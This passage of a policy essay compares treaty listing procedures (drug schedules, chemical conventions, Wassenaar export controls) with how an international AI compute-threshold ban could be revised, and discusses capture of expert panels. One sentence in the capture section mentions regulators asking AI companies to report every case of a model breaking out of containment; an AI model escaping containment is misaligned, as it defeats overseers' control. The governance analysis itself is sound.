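The Protocol has halted 99 percent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the Protocol's mix of incentives and penalties for this success and applies the lesson to cyber threats. Other writers attribute more of it to the circumstances, and their arguments matter for AI even though they weren't writing about it.

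Scholars disagree about whether substitutes or regulation came first. Jehn (2026) argues in *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* that the major producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. Pielke (2012) also argues that innovation came before the treaty, and concludes for climate policy that a binding timetable can't be relied on to produce innovation. But he also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called it a "chicken-and-egg situation" because companies had little reason to develop substitutes without regulation. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes substitutes as uncertain and probably expensive when negotiations began, and credits much of the treaty's success to its adjustable design. On her account, states didn't need to know in 1987 that they could eliminate CFCs, because they could start with a 50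 percent cut and go further as substitutes appeared.

AI has no substitute of this kind. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, so another chemical could replace CFCs. Customers of AI companies want the abilities themselves, including some that a ban is meant to prevent. Specialised or less capable systems could meet part of the demand, for instance in medicine, but wouldn't satisfy a government or company that wanted superintelligence.

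CFCs and AI are more alike in their number of producers. A few chemical companies dominated CFC production, and a few companies train the largest AI models, though algorithmic progress helps others to catch up. That progress would also weaken a fixed compute limit over time, whereas a fixed CFC limit stayed equally strict because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whenever someone releases it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could stop tightening the CFC limit once it reached zero, but states with a compute ban would have to keep revising theirs.

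Harm from ozone loss was also much easier to measure than harm from AI. In the methyl bromide case, the EPA estimated a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the 2005 exemption at 1 in 129,000, while the industry estimated 1 in 200,000. Both sides used the same model, built by the EPA's expert. Nobody can produce comparable figures for lowering a threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so an AI panel would leave governments much more room to pick the expert they liked.

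Tighter rules could benefit existing producers of both CFCs and AI. Jehn writes that DuPont, a major CFC producer, pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing AI models in use, so their owners would keep models too large for newcomers to train lawfully. They might even support later reductions in the limits, which would stop rivals from catching up through better algorithms. But AI companies would have to give up the larger models they were planning to build, whereas DuPont could keep selling refrigerants after the CFC ban.

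## The UN drug conventions: health experts recommend and states vote

Expert panels inform decisions under the Montreal Protocol, but the UN drug conventions give experts more power. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the older of the two main treaties, states can change the treaty's lists of controlled drugs only as the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. They can still reject a recommendation, and in December 2020 they adopted one of WHO's eight recommendations on cannabis.

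The schedules in these treaties determine which drugs the treaties cover. An unlisted drug falls outside them, however dangerous it is, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using a poison as a weapon even if its schedules don't list it. Once a drug is listed, states must generally restrict it to medical and scientific use and punish trafficking in it. Each listing therefore extends a prohibition, and a delay in listing a dangerous drug leaves it outside treaty control in the meantime.

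### Two bodies and two sets of rules

WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses substances. WHO's *48th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* (2025) describe it as an independent group of experts in drugs, medicines and dependence. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 states elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, then decides whether to schedule them, usually at its March session in Vienna. According to the *CND 65 Proceedings Report 2022* (2022), the Commission prefers consensus for most of its business but normally votes on scheduling.

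Any member state or WHO can start the process. The staff and scientists of the chemical weapons body have no such right, and after the Salisbury poisoning this delayed them by months.

The 1961 treaty covers drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* covers others, such as LSD and amphetamines, under different rules.

| | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
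|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | More than half of the members voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Weight of WHO's view | The Commission can accept or reject WHO's recommendation, but not replace it | WHO's assessment settles medical and scientific matters, but the Commission can choose another schedule or none |
| Other factors | None named | Economic, social, legal, administrative and others |
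| Control before a decision | The Commission can require it | Each state must consider it |
| When a change takes effect | When a state receives notice | 180 days after notice |
| Time to request a review by the Economic and Social Council | 90 days | 180 days |
| Right to decline some controls | None | In exceptional circumstances, for new or stricter listings |

The 1971 treaty calls WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", a phrase the 1961 treaty lacks, yet it gives states more discretion. If WHO finds that a sedative is addictive and recommends strict controls, the Commission must accept the finding but can choose lighter controls to protect the drug's manufacturers. Under the 1961 treaty, it could only accept or reject the recommendation.

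A state can decline some controls only if it explains the exceptional circumstances in writing within the 180 days, and it must still apply a minimum set. For a substance newly added to the strictest schedule, that minimum includes licences, prescriptions, trade restrictions and penalties. Under either treaty, a state can ask the Economic and Social Council to confirm, alter or reverse a decision, which normally stays in force during the review.

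The 1971 treaty also requires more evidence than the 1961 treaty before a substance can be listed. WHO has to find that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem. Under the 1961 treaty, a drug qualifies if its abuse and ill effects are similar to those of a listed drug, or if it can be converted into one. A commentary on the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) attributes the 1971 treaty's weaker controls largely to lobbying by drug companies, which wanted protection from new competitors and room to expand their sales.

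### Two years to reclassify cannabis

The 1961 treaty originally put cannabis in both Schedule I, which carries the standard controls, and Schedule IV, which is for Schedule I drugs that are particularly harmful and have no substantial medical advantages to offset the harm. WHO (2019) acknowledged that its expert committee had never formally reviewed this placement. In June 2018 the committee reviewed cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis. That November it reviewed cannabis itself and THC, the drug's main intoxicating compound.

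WHO's *Extract from the Report of the 41st Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* explains why the committee concluded that cannabis didn't meet the criteria for Schedule IV. Cannabis can cause dependence and raises the risk of psychotic illness but, unlike heroin and the other opioids in Schedule IV, it doesn't carry a significant risk of death. Some cannabis preparations also help with pain and epilepsy.

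The WHO expert committee recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I, even though it thought most other drugs there were more dangerous, because public health problems from cannabis were common and global in extent. That is a reasonable position, but pharmacology alone can't determine how to weigh moderate harm to a great many people against severe harm to fewer.

WHO sent its recommendations to the UN on 24 January 2019. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Consideration of the notification from the World Health Organization concerning scheduling* (2020) reports that the recommendations missed a three-month deadline the Commission had set in 1982, so states postponed the vote in March 2019 to give themselves more time. They questioned WHO's experts at two meetings that year. In March 2020 they postponed again because the recommendations were complex, and scheduled the vote for December. More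 than 600 participants from over 100 countries joined online meetings that summer and autumn.

The delay suited opponents. In a joint statement on the website of the Russian Mission in Vienna, a group of states including Russia, Egypt and Singapore praised the second postponement as a "wise decision". But some of the delay was probably due to honest confusion, since the Commission agreed to both postponements by consensus and WHO was still clarifying the wording of one recommendation in August 2020.

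The Commission voted on 2 December 2020, 678 days after WHO's letter. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall nearly eightfold at the slowest rate in the first section's table. The results below come from the decisions that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) sent to governments.

| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
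| Move THC into Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Delete the entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt CBD preparations with no more than 0.2 percent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Three further steps that depended on moving THC | – | – | – | No vote |
| Put certain THC medicines under lighter controls | – | – | – | Treated as rejected |

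If one supporter had switched sides, the first vote would have tied 26–26 and the recommendation would have failed. Under the 1971 treaty's rule, the actual vote would have fallen nine short.

The change had little legal effect. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's press statement *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), cannabis remains subject to all Schedule I controls. Schedule IV had also required each state to take any special measures it thought necessary, including a ban. After the vote, any state could still keep its ban.

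Yet 25 states voted against the change. Their objection seems to have been about what removal would imply about cannabis, since it can't have been mainly about what they would have to do at home. Singapore, which has very strict drug laws but had no vote, was disappointed by the result. Its ambassador, Bhatia (2020), argued in *Reconvened 63rd Session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs* that the votes showed no international consensus on WHO's recommendations. States still disagreed after two years of meetings with the experts, which had given them plenty of information.

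### Why the other recommendations failed

WHO recommended moving THC from the 1971 treaty to the 1961 one so that the same treaty would cover both THC and cannabis, as it already covers both cocaine and coca leaf. The 1961 treaty is stricter, so the vote didn't simply divide strict governments from lenient ones. Canada, Mexico, Uruguay and the United States voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV but against moving THC. Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru did the opposite.

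The two treaties' voting rules made the move especially hard. Adding THC to the 1961 list needed a simple majority, but deleting it from the 1971 list needed 36 votes. If the first step had passed and the second had failed, both treaties would have covered THC. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020) shows that states agreed beforehand to treat the first step as rejected if the second failed. In practice, the move therefore needed 36 votes. It got 23, and four other recommendations failed as a result.

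An AI treaty with several linked limits could have the same problem. Suppose states could lower a training threshold by simple majority but needed a two-thirds majority to change the number of chips people may keep outside monitored sites. If each change made sense only with the other, both would in effect need a two-thirds majority.

The committee thought the separate entry for extracts and tinctures was unnecessary because the treaty might already cover them as preparations of cannabis. It also expected the treaty to cover them as preparations of THC once THC was moved. States had already refused to move THC when they voted on this recommendation, so the second reason no longer held.

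The CBD proposal was the only one with a numerical threshold. An approved epilepsy medicine made from CBD contains up to 0.15 percent THC. The committee recommended a threshold of 0.2 percent, partly because some countries would struggle to measure 0.15 percent accurately. A compute threshold likewise has to allow for what inspectors can measure.

Only six states supported it. Explaining its vote, the United States (2020) objected on legal grounds that the footnote would have created a new category of exempt preparations, which it said only a treaty amendment could do. It also wanted each country to decide for itself what counted as pure CBD. It didn't dispute the science, and it agreed that CBD should be free of international control.

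So not all the failures were disputes about values, and better drafting might have saved some of the recommendations. The CBD vote is especially relevant to the AI drafts, because a treaty that lets experts propose new thresholds should also say whether they can propose exemptions. Otherwise, states will argue about the experts' powers instead of their evidence.

### Coca leaf and the power to recommend nothing

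In October 2025 the committee reviewed coca leaf, the raw material for cocaine, at Bolivia's request. Many people in the Andes chew the leaf or drink it as tea. WHO (2026) reports that the committee found no significant public health risk in these traditional uses. The committee still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because it is easy and profitable to turn into cocaine, and the cocaine market is growing quickly.

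The 1961 treaty allows this, since it covers substances that people can convert into a listed drug. Critics still think the committee got it wrong. WOLA, an American advocacy group on Latin America, says that the four academic teams WHO hired for the review found no evidence that coca leaf is harmful, and it calls the process politicised. *Coca review denouement*, by TNI, a research institute that also campaigns for drug reform, disputes the claim that removing the leaf would weaken controls on cocaine.

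The academic teams and the committee were partly answering different questions. Specialists in dependence can address the medical question of whether coca tea harms the drinker, but they have no special authority on whether delisting the leaf would increase the supply of cocaine, which depends on policing, farming and smuggling. An AI panel would face a similar problem with a model that is harmless as released but easy to retrain into a dangerous one. Its members might know how easy the retraining was but not how many people would attempt it.

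The Commission didn't vote on coca in March 2026, because WHO had recommended no change. Under the 1961 treaty, states could reject most of WHO's cannabis recommendations, but they couldn't take coca off the list against its advice, even with a majority. Bolivia had already secured an exception for itself by withdrawing from the treaty with effect from 2012 and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation that allows coca chewing.

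A technical body with the sole right to propose compute thresholds would have the same power to block changes by doing nothing. If it saw no need for a lower threshold, worried governments couldn't vote for one. Letting governments make proposals too would avoid this, as long as they had to get the body's published advice first.

### New drugs, one at a time

Governments had reported more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances to UNODC by the end of 2023, many of them slight variations on banned drugs. From 2015 to March 2026 the Commission listed roughly 90 new substances, so international controls cover fewer than a tenth of those reported.

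This ratio makes the system look slower than it is, because many new drugs disappear before they harm many people. The measured delay also depends on the starting date. UNODC first received a report of MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic drug that acts like THC but can be much more toxic, in 2015, and the Commission listed it in March 2026, about eleven years later. But only four countries reported it in 2023 and 17 did in 2024, so the response took one to two years from that surge. The 1971 treaty almost guarantees this kind of delay, because WHO needs evidence that a drug is causing a public health problem or good reason to expect that it will.

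Even when the experts act promptly, the yearly calendar of reviews and votes slows the process. The committee reviewed MDMB-FUBINACA in October 2025, and the Commission voted the following March. The listing took effect 180 days after the formal notice, about eleven months after the review.

The Commission has dealt with new opioids in the same piecemeal way. Fentanyl is a powerful painkiller whose molecule chemists can alter in many ways. The Commission listed six variants in 2018 and, according to the *CND Proceedings Report 2019* (2019), four more a year later. Since 2021 it has also listed about a dozen nitazenes, another family of very strong opioids. Both nitazenes it added in March 2026 have caused overdose deaths, and one is closely related to etonitazene, which has been on the 1961 list from the beginning.

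An entry in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty covers the named drug, its salts and some simple chemical variations. Chemists get round this by changing another part of the molecule.

Some countries have banned whole families of related drugs. China banned fentanyl-related substances in May 2019, a year after the United States had banned them temporarily. The United Kingdom banned nitazenes as a family in January 2025, and China did the same that July. The UN schedules do not list either family as a whole. Under both treaties, WHO assesses "a substance", and evidence about one molecule may not hold for related ones, some of which could be useful medicines.

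A ban on a chemical family also leaves out drugs outside that family. Many analysts think that China's ban on the fentanyl family encouraged producers to switch to nitazenes, opioids with a different chemical structure that the ban didn't cover. But the ban did stop producers from getting around the law by slightly altering fentanyl.

The 1961 treaty lets the Commission act before WHO finishes assessing a new drug, by ordering states to apply all the Schedule I controls provisionally. National temporary bans, like the one the US Supreme Court upheld in *Touby* and those on which Britain's drugs council advises, serve the same purpose. The system may change. UNODC's *CND and CCPCJ reconvened sessions* describes a new expert panel that was to start meeting in 2026 and recommend improvements before the Commission's review of drug policy in 2029.

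### Lists of AI methods

A compute threshold avoids the problem of listing banned items one by one. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP applies whatever the model's design, so a developer can't escape it by altering the design slightly. When the threshold goes out of date, one decision updates it for everybody.

Some AI drafts also list methods or lines of research, which makes the drug schedules a closer comparison for them. Under ControlAI's bill, a new research objective would stay off the banned list until the Home Secretary noticed it and Parliament approved adding it, though the bill's general ban on developing superintelligence might still cover it. Describing the banned research broadly would help, but it would also catch harmless research and leave scientists less sure of what is legal.

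The whitelist in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this default by keeping a new method out of monitored training until the technical body approves it. If that body were as slow as the drug system, both dangerous and safe methods would stay banned while it deliberated. Developers would then have good reason to send it evidence quickly, whereas makers of new drugs benefit for as long as WHO doesn't know about the drugs.

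## Asbestos and export controls: lists that one state can block

The UN drugs commission reclassified cannabis by 27 votes to 25. If the decision had required consensus, any one of the 25 opposing states could have blocked it. Two current systems require consensus. Members of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, agreed in 2006 that a form of asbestos meets the criteria for listing, but they have failed to list it at ten conferences in a row. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate controls on sensitive exports, Russia has kept several new technologies off the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

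### How a chemical gets onto the Rotterdam list

Listing a chemical in Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention doesn't ban it. Each of the 167 member states says whether it will accept imports, and exporting states must make their companies comply with that decision. Exporters must also label listed chemicals with their hazards. If asbestos were listed, a country that wanted it could keep buying it, with better information about the risks.

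The process starts when countries in at least two regions report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. The Chemical Review Committee, a panel of experts appointed by the member states, checks the reports against the treaty's criteria. If reports from two regions pass, it recommends listing the chemical. The committee often declines to recommend a listing. IISD's *CRC-21 advances work on pesticides amid evolving HHPs governance landscape* describes a meeting where the committee considered 35 reports on 18 pesticides and found that many failed, in particular because governments hadn't assessed the risk under their own conditions of use.

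The conference of member states then decides by consensus, which can be quick if nobody objects. In June 2022, members agreed to list decabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant, and the decision bound all of them from 22 October without ratification (copy of the decision from the Government of Canada, 2022).

### Ten conferences on white asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre used mainly in cement building materials. The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing but couldn't agree to list it. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after a new government in Quebec withdrew support for the province's last asbestos mines, but other producers continued to object. A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017, which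 an American specialist called "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*.

The most recent attempt to list chrysotile was in May 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records 33 countries and the EU speaking in favour and six countries against. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence.

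The scientific objection is weak because the WHO's cancer agency classifies all forms of asbestos, including chrysotile, as carcinogenic to humans. Governments are more candid when they object on economic grounds, since Russia and Kazakhstan are among the largest producers and India is a large buyer. The listing criteria don't mention jobs or export income, but because listing requires consensus, a government can object for any reason.

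Chrysotile is no longer unusual, because in 2025 the members listed only two of the ten chemicals the committee had recommended. The table shows the opponents of six of the others, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) and Allan and colleagues.

| Chemical | Main use | States opposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile | Building materials | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |
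| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Industry | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Soil pesticide | Iran, Russia |
| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia |

Different countries object to different products. Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and Iran all supported listing chrysotile and then opposed at least one pesticide. They seem to be protecting particular industries rather than rejecting the treaty, but their objections can block a listing either way.

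Some deadlocks do end. Members agreed in 2015 that certain fenthion sprays, which African farmers use against flocks of crop-eating birds, met the criteria, but a few countries objected that they had no alternative. Ten years later, in 2025, everyone accepted the listing. One observer wondered whether help from the treaty's secretariat, including a webinar on other ways to control the birds, had changed minds.

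### Failed attempts to allow a vote

The members have never settled the voting rules for their conference, and in 2025 they postponed the question to the next conference, due in 2027. Settling those rules wouldn't stop one state from blocking changes to Annex III, because Article 22 of the treaty separately requires consensus for them.

In 2017 a group of African states proposed amending the treaty to let a three-quarters majority list a chemical when attempts at consensus failed, but the conference didn't adopt the proposal. In 2023 supporters of reform tried to avoid the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to get onto Annex III. Its rules would have bound only the states that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority that a treaty amendment needs. Under the amendment rules that the Rotterdam Convention secretariat sets out, three-quarters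 of the members, or 126 of today's 167, would also have had to ratify it before it took effect.

The new annex might not have helped much with chrysotile, because the most useful duties fall on exporting countries, and two of those, Russia and Kazakhstan, could have declined to ratify it.

In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed a rule change in the other direction, under which the conference could drop an item from its agenda if three ordinary meetings had failed to complete it. A state could then have permanently removed a proposed listing by objecting three times. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

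Some countries resist voting partly because listing a chemical can have effects the treaty does not control. Several developing countries worried that private certifiers of farm products treat a listing as a reason to ban a pesticide, so farmers could lose export markets because of a rule about information. Observers replied that the major certifiers already class the chemicals whose listing was blocked as hazardous.

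### A stricter treaty that moves more easily

The Stockholm Convention deals with persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances. A listing there is much more serious than a Rotterdam listing because it usually commits states to eliminate the chemical. Yet its 186 members have added at least 19 substances since 2009.

Parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants try for consensus first, but if that fails, three-quarters of those present and voting can list a chemical. A state that can't accept a listing has a year to opt out. When it joins, a state may also declare that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing, as India and Australia have done. The parties first voted in 2015, when they listed pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's opposition.

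The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that Russia opposed listing a group of water-repellent chemicals and called for more research. The conference listed them anyway in 2025, with exemptions for specific uses. A country that objects to a listing under the Stockholm Convention may lose a vote and can opt out if it does, so it has more to gain from bargaining for an exemption than from holding out.

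Chlorpyrifos shows the difference between the two treaties most clearly. When their conferences met jointly in Geneva in 2025, members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate the insecticide, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Under the Rotterdam Convention, Russia's objection blocked even a requirement that exporters respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept it.

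An opt-out would work badly for an AI ban. If a state opts out of controls on a persistent pollutant, its pollution crosses borders and harms others, but cuts by the other states still reduce the total. A state that opted out of a lower compute threshold could train the model that the others had agreed not to build.

### Yearly revisions at Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the governments that planned the successor wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology trade. Russia became a founding member and has the same veto as every other member.

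The members of Wassenaar, which isn't a treaty, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government then puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export. Government specialists in an Experts Group review proposed changes during the year, and the members adopt the agreed changes at a meeting in Vienna each December. According to the strategic studies group CFISS, adding a new technology can take up to three years.

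Many of the changes revise numerical thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updates to the entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites. It also reports that members removed underwater lights and some temperature sensors, which they no longer consider militarily significant. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) gives some of the figures that reached EU law. For example, the general threshold for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts.

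SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, finds that members have kept making small updates to the list, although a Russian veto has stopped several additions. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the control groups agreed few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. Russia has let members relax old controls but not add new ones on quantum computers or chipmaking tools.

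Consensus alone doesn't explain this. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, also works by consensus, but Russia isn't a member. The group recently tightened its threshold for machines that build DNA. It used to cover machines that make continuous chains of more than 1,500 units, and now covers those that make chains of more than 500. A compute ban would mostly need similar changes to its thresholds.

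The other members can't expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and Russia wouldn't agree to be removed. According to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), Russia values membership for its international status and the power to veto anything that could harm Russia's economic or security interests.

### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Governments that wanted the blocked controls began to adopt them on their own. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. VATupdate reports that the first EU summary of national lists covered 2023 Dutch and Spanish controls on items including equipment for making chips and quantum computers. France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted lists, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In September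 2024 the United States introduced its own controls and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with matching ones.

EU law lets one member state require licences for items on another's list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of national control lists to help governments do this. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest, from July. Even with the compilation, companies have no single common list that shows what needs a licence across the EU.

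Adding the items to that common list was legally awkward because updates must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in the international control groups or under treaties, and Wassenaar had reached no agreement on these items. The Commission updates the list by delegated act, the same kind of instrument it could use to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

The Commission solved this by having the member states make the commitments without Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted the new list in September, and it took effect in November. An exporter could argue that this stretches the law, because the states made their promises to one another and not to Wassenaar, which Cyprus doesn't belong to.

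They repeated the procedure in 2026. Member states accepted more commitments on 15 April, and the wider list took effect on 20 November. The 2025 version had covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is roughly 15,800.

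The 2026 version also covers data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, the score divided by the relevant area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip that scores 2,400 would need a licence if its relevant area were 400 square millimetres (a density of 6.0) but not if it were 500 (4.8). A group of willing states thus tightened a hardware threshold twice in about a year, while Wassenaar's own changes mostly loosened controls.

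EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported that the UK would adopt entries similar to the EU's from 16 December 2025, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) expects Norway to match the latest EU list. Russia remains a Wassenaar member, and the next annual meeting is due in December 2026. EU sanctions ban selling Russia anything on the EU's common list, so its veto did not let it keep buying these technologies from European companies.

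The Commission has been far more active on export controls than under the AI Act. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 24 July, shows six delegated acts updating the export list between September 2021 and December 2025. An outside process gives the Commission new commitments to carry into EU law each year, but no such process prompts revision of the AI Act's threshold.

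### The case for consensus

A government that nobody can outvote has less reason to leave an agreement. Russia still exchanges information on arms transfers with the other Wassenaar members, although this is probably less useful while many of them are arming Ukraine. Consensus also protects sovereignty, since foreign governments cannot change what a country's companies may sell without its government's consent. Small states with few diplomats benefit too, because they can block a rule that larger states wrote without considering them.

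Perhaps the best argument for requiring consensus is that Wassenaar has no inspectors or courts, so a government that lost a vote could ignore the result. A majority vote against Russia wouldn't have made Russia control its own exports of quantum technology, but it would have given the other members a common list. Many of them are now building one without a vote.

This argument is less persuasive for the Rotterdam Convention. When a substance is listed, exporting countries must label it, provide information about it and respect the importing country's decision. Russia and Kazakhstan could do this without closing a mine. They could leave the treaty if outvoted, but importing countries would not lose these protections for chrysotile, because neither country provides them now.

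Whether one state should be able to block changes to an AI treaty depends on which state it is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives vetoes only to the United States and China, whose cooperation it needs to work. If every member had a veto, a country with no large data centres could block a new threshold until it won an unrelated concession.

### What the deadlocks cost

Campaigners measure the harm from the chrysotile deadlock in deaths. The Australian Council of Trade Unions told the 2025 conference that more than 200,000 people a year die from asbestos-related disease. But these diseases usually take decades to appear, so most of the deaths result from exposure before the deadlock began in 2006. A listing also wouldn't have banned the trade, so the deadlock can account for only part of the harm still to come, and nobody knows how large a part.

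Because chrysotile remains unlisted, importing countries have gone nearly twenty years without warnings about it or help from exporting governments in enforcing their decisions. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss labour charity, and some unions have suggested that the asbestos lobby also uses the failure to list chrysotile to claim that people can use it safely. AI developers could likewise present a failure to agree on lowering an outdated compute threshold as evidence that training just below it is safe.

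The Wassenaar deadlock mainly delayed controls and made them less uniform. The Netherlands and Spain had controls in 2023, but the EU as a whole had none on these items until November 2025. In the meantime, a company in a member state without its own list could often export them without a licence. It's hard to say how many dangerous sales this allowed. Most exports go ahead even when they are controlled. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (25 June 2026), EU governments recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024 and refused only 487 exports. The system also deters some companies from applying at all, and governments can use it to see who is buying.

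### When a smaller group is enough

A smaller group of countries controlled chipmaking equipment fairly well because so few countries make it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a Dutch licence rule covers the whole world supply. The group can withhold this equipment without Russia's agreement because Russia can't make it. The group would lose some of its advantage if other countries learned to build the equipment, and they have a reason to try if the controls look like one bloc's policy.

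Such a group would do much less for asbestos, because it needs the exporting states to join and they refuse. Importing countries can each ban chrysotile at home, but they can't make Russian or Kazakh exporters label it.

A ban on AI training has something in common with both the asbestos and the export control lists. If China vetoed a lower threshold, the United States and its allies could adopt the lower threshold themselves, but it would restrain only their own developers. To slow training in China, they would also have to withhold chips, and China, having accepted inspections in exchange for an equal say, might then withdraw from the treaty.

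## Who sits on the expert body, and who influences it

A government or company that can't block a new threshold can still try to influence the experts who propose it. That may be easier than winning a vote of states, since a technical panel may have only about twenty members.

### How capture happens

Companies, governments and campaigners can all capture an expert body, even without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as a prime candidate for capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

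The simplest way for companies to influence the experts is through the information they supply. According to the European Commission, the EU's scientific panel helped write questions asking OpenAI and Anthropic to report every case of a model breaking out of containment. The experts' understanding of the problem therefore depends heavily on what the companies noticed and chose to report. Companies can also overwhelm an agency with technical material that only other companies can afford to answer, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture" in 2010.

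Developers may also influence an expert body through staff who move between the two. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British institute that tests AI models and became its chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Still, neither Leung's move nor Kelly's shows that anyone acted improperly, and the institutes need people with industry experience.

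Whoever controls appointments can often get the advice they want without arguing with the experts. In October 2017, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He presented this as a rule against conflicts of interest, but didn't bar scientists with industry funding. Two federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020 because the agency hadn't properly justified it. An AI agency could likewise exclude anyone with public research funding, which would rule out many of the academics who don't work for developers.

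Experts can also lean one way because they share training and assumptions. A panel whose members had all spent their careers on compute thresholds might be slow to notice that compute had stopped being a good measure.

*Law Proofing the Future* focuses on the big technology companies, but other groups also have reasons to interfere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the industries that AI threatens. A lawyers' association might support a low threshold to keep capable legal software off the market, and could cite safety as its reason.

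### Evidence from AI policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how the industry exerts influence. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
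| Managing what information regulators get | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. For a compute ban, this suggests watching for a threshold that starts too high or comes down too late. But the study records what 17 people believed and doesn't test whether lobbying changed any particular rule.

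*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments to AI regulators, cites an older study that did look at whether comments changed the final rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules. They found that only business commenters influenced the rules, and that their influence grew as they sent a larger share of the comments. The rules dated from 1994 to 2001 and had nothing to do with AI, but a US agency would normally use the same procedure to change a threshold.

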